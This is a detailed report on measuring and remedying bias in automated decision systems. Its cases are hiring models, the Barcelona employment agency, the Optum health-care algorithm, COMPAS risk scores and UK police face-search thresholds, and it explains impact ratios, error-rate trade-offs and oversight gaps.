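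When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis that also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

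Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, leaving out any with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences by chance, so they also applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

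| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The shortfall is how many more of a group's applications the models would have recommended if they had treated that group like the most-selected group at each affected position. It was about 29 per 100 applications to those positions for Black applicants and about 25 per 100 for Asian applicants. Fewer than a quarter of the affected positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so correcting a small number of models could have removed much of the problem, but the pooled figures did not show which models those were.

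Sorting the positions by type of work didn't help much either. For computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although a sixth of the individual positions had adverse impact. The combined figures fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

These results depend on self-reported race, and about 62% of applicants didn't identify themselves as belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues think they have undercounted the harm, because they couldn't include affected applicants who gave no race, as well as positions where too few people gave one. They are probably right about the total number of people affected, but the true ratio for any one position could be higher or lower than the measured one, for the same reason as in the New York audits. The applicants also came from many countries, including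 India and the UK, so US racial categories and US employment law fit some of them badly.

A recommendation only gets an applicant considered, and the data don't show who would have been good at the work, so the shortfall also doesn't measure how many people were wrongly denied jobs. An employer might be able to justify a disparity by showing that the games predict job performance, but the study didn't test whether they do.

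The vendor, pymetrics, had already tried to prevent this. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it aimed to remove bias from every model it produced, and outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The games also contain no names, addresses or other obvious signs of race. The study doesn't establish why gaps appeared anyway. The people who applied for a position may have differed from those on whom the company had tested the model. A pooled audit would have given the company no reason to look for the cause.

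Given these results, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. They note that the New York rules seem to steer auditors toward pooling data instead, since the city's own example combines data from several employers before calculating any ratio.

The study also found a harm that comparing groups would not reveal. Of the people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected by chance if the models' decisions were independent. Applicants' game results remain in use for 330 days, so a poor result can affect applications to more than one employer. The researchers found no such excess when they ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. An audit of a single employer can't detect the pattern,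 because each employer sees only its own rejections.

### The Barcelona employment agency

An overall figure also hid gaps at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search a database of candidates using a commercial platform, TalentClue, then draw up a shortlist by hand. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

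Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shortlisting results looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 to €24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
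| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

Women did as well as men for part-time jobs and jobs paying under €15,000, but worse for full-time and better-paid jobs. Candidates don't choose which vacancies analysts consider them for, so a tendency among women to apply for part-time jobs can't by itself explain the pattern. But the data don't include skills or experience, and 24% of the records don't give the candidate's gender.

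Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found this system non-discriminatory. This is a little unfair to New York, because an audit there would cover shortlisting as well as final hiring and might have detected some of the difference. More fundamentally, the law might not apply to such a system at all, because the analysts search a bank of registered candidates, and New York's rules exempt searches of that kind.

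Even after the gaps were measured, the agency couldn't tell what caused them. TalentClue doesn't disclose how it matches and ranks candidates. It lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, whom the search left out, or why they rejected candidates. The gaps could come from the candidate pool, the software or the analysts' choices, and Galdón-Clavell couldn't separate these possible causes. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells audits and could benefit from the paper's recommendation of continuous monitoring, but the missing records would hinder any investigator.

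The gap between men and women also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the agency had no record of retraining the software or trying to reduce the difference. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell by half, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap to a little over three points, so something else must have changed too. If the agency had introduced a correction in 2019, it could easily have credited it with an improvement that was already under way.

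## From a measured gap to its cause and a remedy

Barcelona Activa couldn't tell what had caused the gaps in its shortlists, so it couldn't know what to change. Many organisations have this problem after an audit, because different faults can produce the same numbers.

### One gap, several possible causes

The hiring tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women deducted points for breaks in employment, but the same two selection rates could have come from any of these causes:

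| Cause | How it could produce the gap | A change that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The training records include few women, so the tool judges their applications less accurately | Gather more records of women |
| Badly chosen target | The tool predicts whom managers would have liked, and the managers undervalued women | Predict how well people do the job |
| Proxy | The tool deducts points for career breaks, which more of the women have | Drop the deduction unless it is relevant to the job |
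| Threshold | Men and women have similar scores, but many women fall just below the cut-off | Move the cut-off, as UK police did for a time with face searches |
| Different circumstances | Fewer of the women hold a licence that the job requires | Help more women to get the licence |

A remedy for the wrong cause may have no effect, or may make matters worse. If managers undervalued women and the tool learned from their ratings, gathering more ratings would only make it better at reproducing the managers' prejudice. Lowering the cut-off would let more women through, but the tool would still rank them below men who were no better at the job.

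The impact ratio is 0.8 in every row of the table, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell the causes apart. They might retrain the tool without data on career breaks, recalculate the ratio at several cut-offs, or compare the scores with how well people later did the job. More than one cause may also contribute to the gap.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives developers of medical software a separate question for each source of bias. One of its examples is a model for predicting strokes that relied on records of colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they all show up in the records of people who use health care a lot, so the model could work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. Dropping the irrelevant predictors might fix that, but adding more patients to the data wouldn't.

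### Cost as a stand-in for need

A badly chosen target can be hard to notice, because the model may predict it very well. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' health outcomes.

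The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital wanted to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. This data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

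No medical dataset has a column for future health needs, as Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. The developer had instead trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. This choice was common in the industry and not obviously foolish, since sick people tend to cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

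Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

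But the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared the scores with costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor who checked only whether it predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found nothing wrong.

The scores were misleading because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, along with distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They didn't measure how much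 each contributed.

To estimate how the gap affected the programme, they simulated a ranking without it. They replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the people automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages describe who would fill the places, not the proportion of Black patients who would get one.

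The simulation used patients' actual health in a year for which a real algorithm would have to predict it, so no real algorithm is likely to match the simulation. The researchers also tested a change that a developer could make, by training three models in the same way, on the same kind of data, and varying only what each model was trained to predict.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
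|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to a hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money. So even after the cause of the bias is found, someone has to decide whether the programme should put illness or savings first.

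The doctors' judgement did little to offset the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each risk-score band the same but picked the patients at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the training process unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

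This test used past records, and Obermeyer and colleagues said only that they hoped to put an improved version into use. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, to disprove the findings or stop using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that doctors also used their own knowledge of patients. The study does support the claim about cost, but the bias came from using cost as the thing to predict. In 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use, but did not say whether Optum's was one of them.

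Finding a better target may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three.

A single change may help one group much more than another. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* tested a new version of a tool for finding medically frail adults on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The old version missed a larger share of frail people in each minority group than among white enrollees, by 10 to 13 percentage points. The new version found more frail people in every group. It cut the gap for American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees from 11.6 points to 6.3, but the gap for Black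 enrollees fell only from 12.8 to 11.5, and for Hispanic enrollees it stayed at about 10. These gaps were similar in size but responded differently to the same redesign, so they probably had different causes.

### The COMPAS dispute

The developer of the health-care algorithm confirmed the researchers' measurements. For COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the two sides could not agree on which measurement mattered.

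For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The county used these scores, which run from 1 to 10, in deciding whom to release before trial. The journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The counts in the table come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

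| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a score above 4 | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a score of 4 or below | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a score above 4 and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a high score as white defendants who didn't. The developer, Northpointe, pointed to the last row, where a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone. Under its later name, Equivant, the company said in *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists had used error rates that ignored the groups' different rates of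 reoffending.

Both sides described the same data correctly. To see how both findings can hold, it helps to define four quantities for a group of defendants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

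In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 0.7, for example, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

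FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to explain the dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs on the right side, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
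|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (three for every seven correct) | 129 | 77 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 129/500 = 26% | 77/700 = 11% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable. But someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the group with the higher base rate.

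Northpointe's reply explains much of the gap in Broward County, but not all of it. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both races, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Making flags equally reliable for both races and equally likely to catch reoffenders would therefore have narrowed the gap but could not have closed it.

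Differences in criminal record and age also account for part of the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were 1.7 times as high. Whether that adjustment is fair depends on why the records differ, since a person's record also reflects how closely police watched their neighbourhood.

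### Choosing between remedies

Suppose Broward County decided that false positive rates of 45% and 23% were unacceptable. It would still have to choose a remedy. It could make the false positive rates equal and keep flags equally reliable, but Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. It could instead match both kinds of error, perhaps by using a different cut-off for each race. With both error rates at the white defendants' level, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Different cut-offs could also mean that two people with the same score are treated differently because of their race.

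One reply to such impossibility results is that fairness may not require exact equality. Chouldechova shows that letting PPV differ even slightly between groups allows a much wider range of error rates. A county might accept flags that are a few points less reliable for one group if this greatly reduces the false positive gap. The equation describes this trade-off, but whoever is responsible for the tool has to decide how much difference is tolerable.

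Another reply is that some measures matter more than others in a given use. If a high score adds 12 months to a sentence, a gap of 21 points in false positive rates means that Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who wouldn't. The false positive rate directly measures harm in this case. But if a high score gets someone extra support, a false positive does little harm, while a false negative may leave someone without help they need. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that an algorithm can't satisfy every definition of fairness, and chose to test whether the score reflected health needs because the hospital was using it to allocate care.

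Better predictions also shrink the conflict. If the PPV in the example above were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3% instead of 26% and 11%. One would still be more than twice the other, but the difference would harm far fewer people. COMPAS was far less accurate than this. According to ProPublica, it ranked the risks of two randomly chosen defendants correctly only about 64% of the time.

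The base rates are also open to question. COMPAS data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders of one race more often, that group's base rate will look too high, and comparing error rates between groups may be misleading. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

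These replies make the conflict less severe in practice or give a reason to prefer one measure over another for a particular decision, but they do not change the mathematics.

### Correcting every flagged decision

An organisation might hope to find and reverse each biased decision instead of choosing between measures. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. Barach trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance a job applicant. The model used education, weekly hours and type of employer, which Barach classed as merit, along with sex, race and whether the person was over 40.

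The audit scored each person twice, once as they were and once with sex, race and age group set to the values of the privileged groups, and flagged any decision that changed. This is a good way to find people whom the model rejected because of a protected attribute. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of those people, while reviewing the same number of people from disadvantaged groups found 6%.

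Barach then reversed every flagged decision. The impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-white people, both still well below 0.8. In a similar test on the COMPAS data, the ratio for Black defendants rose from 0.645 to 0.703.

The correction also helped women less than the rise in the ratio suggests. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions in the Adult data. Correcting them turned rejections into approvals in 0.9% of all decisions and approvals into rejections in 7.1%. If women made up the same share of the test data as of the whole dataset, the correction raised their selection rate from about 1.4% to 3.6% and cut men's from about 18% to 8%. Much of the rise in the ratio therefore came from levelling down, or making the better-off group worse off. In the COMPAS test, by contrast, nearly all the reversals helped the person concerned.

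Barach attributes the remaining gap to proxies. Setting everyone's sex to male doesn't change their weekly hours, and if women work fewer paid hours, a model that rewards long hours will still favour men. Deleting sex from the data, which Ferrara calls "fairness through unawareness", would fail for the same reason.

Barach describes the remainder as a property of the world and the data, "not a defect of the audit". This seems partly right. In the original records, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. A model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would therefore fail the four-fifths rule, and re-scoring would not change the incomes.

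But the audit could only flag the influence of attributes that Barach had told it to test. It didn't test whether education and hours should count as merit, and Barach lists as a limitation that proxies left out of the audit restrict what it can detect. If a job doesn't need long hours, rewarding them may be the kind of bias an employer would want an audit to find, but if the job does need them, some of the remaining gap may be justified. The figure of 0.449 fits either case, so calling the remainder no defect assumes that it is justified, which the audit was supposed to help determine.

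The target is also doubtful, because income is a poor measure of how well someone would do a job, particularly if employers have paid women less for the same work. The cut-off may have made the disparity worse. The model advanced only 12.8% of people, although about 24% had high incomes, and a strict cut-off often makes the ratio between groups more unequal when their average scores differ. An analyst could retrain the model without weekly hours, or lower the cut-off, and see how much the ratio changed. To know whether either change was right, the employer would still need evidence about who does the job well.

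## A bias found, reduced and restored in UK police face searches

In 2024, UK police tried one of the simplest remedies for a biased system, which is to move a cut-off. They had learned that their national face-search software wrongly matched some groups far more often than others, so they raised the score a photo needed to count as a match. This reduced both the bias and the number of leads, and police reversed the change the next month.

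### How a search works

The Police National Database pools records from forces across the UK. It includes about 19 million custody photos, which police take when they detain someone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published by the UK's interior ministry, police search these photos about 25,000 times a month with software from the company Cognitec. A search has five steps:

1. An officer uploads a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera.
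2. The software compares the probe with the custody photos and gives each photo a similarity score.
3. The software discards every photo that scores below a threshold and lists the rest as candidates, with the best match first.
4. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye and passes on any that seem to match.
5. An investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence before acting on it.

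Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, not proof. This matters because the person in the probe image may have no photo in the database, in which case every candidate is the wrong person. Raising the threshold makes the software list fewer wrong people, but it also makes it miss more of the right ones.

A false match directly affects the person whose database photo was wrongly matched, and who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image. The wrongly matched person is usually, though not always, of the same sex and ethnic group as the person police are looking for.

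### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The testers used photos of 401 people recruited through acting agencies and the Police Cadets. They searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database held another photo of the same person, and in 3,914 it didn't.

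With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so an auditor who stopped there would have found almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared once the testers applied a threshold and included the searches for people who weren't in the database.

At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of those searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9 it returned no false matches, but when there was a correct match to find, it found it in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The table gives these results as counts per 1,000 searches and includes a threshold in between.

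| Errors per 1,000 searches | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches at 0.8 | 40 | 55 | 0.4 |
| False matches at 0.85 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| False matches at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right person missed at 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Right person missed at 0.85 | 8 | 32 | 31 |
| Right person missed at 0.9 | 21 | 131 | 87 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore removes the gap in false matches but creates one in missed matches. At 0.9, the software misses 44 more Black people than white people per 1,000 searches, and 110 more Black people than Asian people.

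These gaps harm different people. A false match can send police to the home of someone who had nothing to do with the crime. A missed match usually leaves a suspect unidentified, which harms the victim and the investigation. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a miss can harm the person they are looking for. Someone who thinks false matches are worse could reasonably prefer 0.9 despite its uneven misses.

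The choice may also be less stark than it looks, because on these photos a modest increase in the threshold would have removed most of the bias with little drawback. At 0.85, the software missed Black and white people about equally often, and the remaining differences in false matches were too small to be statistically significant.

The averages also hide a large difference between women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. For white women it was 0.1%, the source of the widely reported figure of "almost 100 times". That ratio is very imprecise because the rate for white people seems to rest on about one false match, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

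The test's exact rates are a poor guide to real searches. The laboratory's photos were mostly sharp and well posed, but a CCTV still may be neither. The real database is about 100 times larger, so a search has more chances to find a lookalike, and the rate of false matches at any given threshold is probably higher. The real database is also unlikely to hold equal numbers of each group.

The mix of people whom police search for also affects who ends up on the lists. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the probe images had matched the mix of people arrested. White people made up about 82% of the arrests in the figures it used, but 43% of the people whom the software would have wrongly ranked first. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of those wrongly ranked first. The laboratory also found that changing the mix of probe images could affect the lists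 more than the software's bias did. So police could even out the software's error rates and still put some groups on the lists more often by searching for them more often.

### Why police reversed the change

The first signs of bias appeared before the laboratory's work. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The tests also found that a recent upgrade had increased correct matches sevenfold.

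In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory that the software was more likely to return false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the next month police leaders reversed the decision.

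The fall in the share of searches that returned a match, from 56% to 14%, doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. If the higher threshold worked as well as 0.9 did in the laboratory, it would have found 92% of the right people and returned no false matches. For 14% of searches to produce a match, about 15% of the probe images must then have shown someone in the database (0.14/0.92 = 0.15). The lower threshold could have found the right person in at most that 15% of searches, so nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned a match at that threshold would have returned only the wrong people.

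The assumptions may overrate the software. Blurred photos get lower scores, so the higher threshold may have discarded many correct matches as well. To find out, police could have sampled the searches that gave a match only at the lower threshold and checked how many led to the right person. Without such a check, the forces' complaint is evidence that they had fewer names to investigate, but not that they were solving fewer crimes.

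Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police time. This weakens the operational case for the lower threshold, since officers have to review each extra candidate.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's results. It said the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Outsiders can't easily judge how limited those circumstances are, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's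 results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.75, the false match rate for Black women was 38.5%.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about it only the week before, and called this disappointing given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. For more than a year, then, most of the people who knew about the bias wanted to keep using the software, and the regulator had no chance to question the reversal.

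### Whether human review makes up for the bias

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. It says in its summary that trained operators and investigators review the results by eye, and that no decision rests on the software alone. After the laboratory's findings, police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these checks.

The laboratory didn't test human review, which it described as beyond the scope of its evaluation. Review could prevent many mistakes, but it would not necessarily make the error rates more equal. Suppose operators reject nine out of ten false matches, whoever is in the photo. At a threshold of 0.8, errors per 1,000 searches would fall from 55 to 5.5 for Black people and from 0.4 to 0.04 for white people. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio between the groups would be the same. To make the rates equal, operators would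 have to be better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people, and only an experiment with human reviewers could show whether they are.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others knew but didn't always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. They found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

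These findings undermine the claim that review happens at every step, which was the reason for thinking the lower threshold was safe. They don't show that review usually fails, since the inspectors described the worst failures as few.

Police also lack good records of errors in these searches. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from the searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. Police and crime commissioners, who oversee the forces, responded to the laboratory's findings by attributing the lack of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

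CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectors found police don't always log their searches. Someone could therefore become a suspect because of a false match without the search appearing in the figures. CaraComp also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If police counted these matches in the same way as in 2024, the share was higher than before they raised the threshold.

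### The replacement software

The Home Office's longer-term answer is a different algorithm, made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same 401 people and kinds of photos. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found the right person in every search and returned no false matches, so there were no gaps between groups.

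Outside that range, some gaps came back. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match. The rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people, with a rate of 90.2% for Black women.

This is still a large improvement. Cognitec's software had significant racial gaps in false matches even when its overall false match rate was 2.7%, whereas Idemia's had significant differences only by age at a rate of 5%. Police also may not have to make the choice they thought they faced in 2024, between finding suspects and treating groups equally, because a wide range of thresholds produces no errors.

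But the perfect score was partly due to an easy test. Poor photos change the match scores, and the laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit their images. If they lowered it to get more matches from blurred CCTV, they could bring back some of the errors that the laboratory didn't see at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. The evidence covers good photos at suitable settings, so it doesn't fully support the Home Office's description of the software as "without bias".

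Police are also still waiting for the new software. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to run operational tests early in 2026 and bring it into use that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says forces will be able to introduce it "from next year". By then, more than two years will have passed since police chiefs learned of the bias. They could have kept a higher threshold in the meantime, since that needed no new software.

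### What the new law would change

In the same announcement, the government promised a new legal framework. It plans an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. Police technologies would have to undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and forces would have to follow a legal code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

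A requirement to test for bias would not by itself have changed what happened in 2024. Police already had an independent test, and public bodies already had a legal duty to consider equality in their decisions. But no outside body both knew the results and could object when police lowered the threshold. The watchdog might fill that role if forces have to tell it their test results and any changes to their settings.

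It is not yet clear whether they will. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said they don't settle who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, which safeguards will be in the law itself and which in the code, or whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. As of mid-November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

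### The pause in Essex

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they pass and alert officers when a face resembles one on a list of wanted people. Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* links the pause to concerns about demographic bias and says that the force had commissioned University of Cambridge academics to study the system.

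The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its cameras before the regulator audited it. In March 2026 the regulator said it was still working with the force to make sure these problems were addressed. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August the regulator called on police using facial recognition to follow its recommendations.

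Police forces in the rest of the country did not join the pause. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition in March 2026, and the government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans. Supporters point to a trial in Croydon, south London, where the cameras captured about 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests. The Metropolitan Police reported only one false alert.

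That is good evidence that false alerts were rare in Croydon. But one false alert is too few for a comparison between groups, and the figure leaves out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. A system could raise almost no false alerts and still recognise one group less reliably than another, as Cognitec's software did in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.9.

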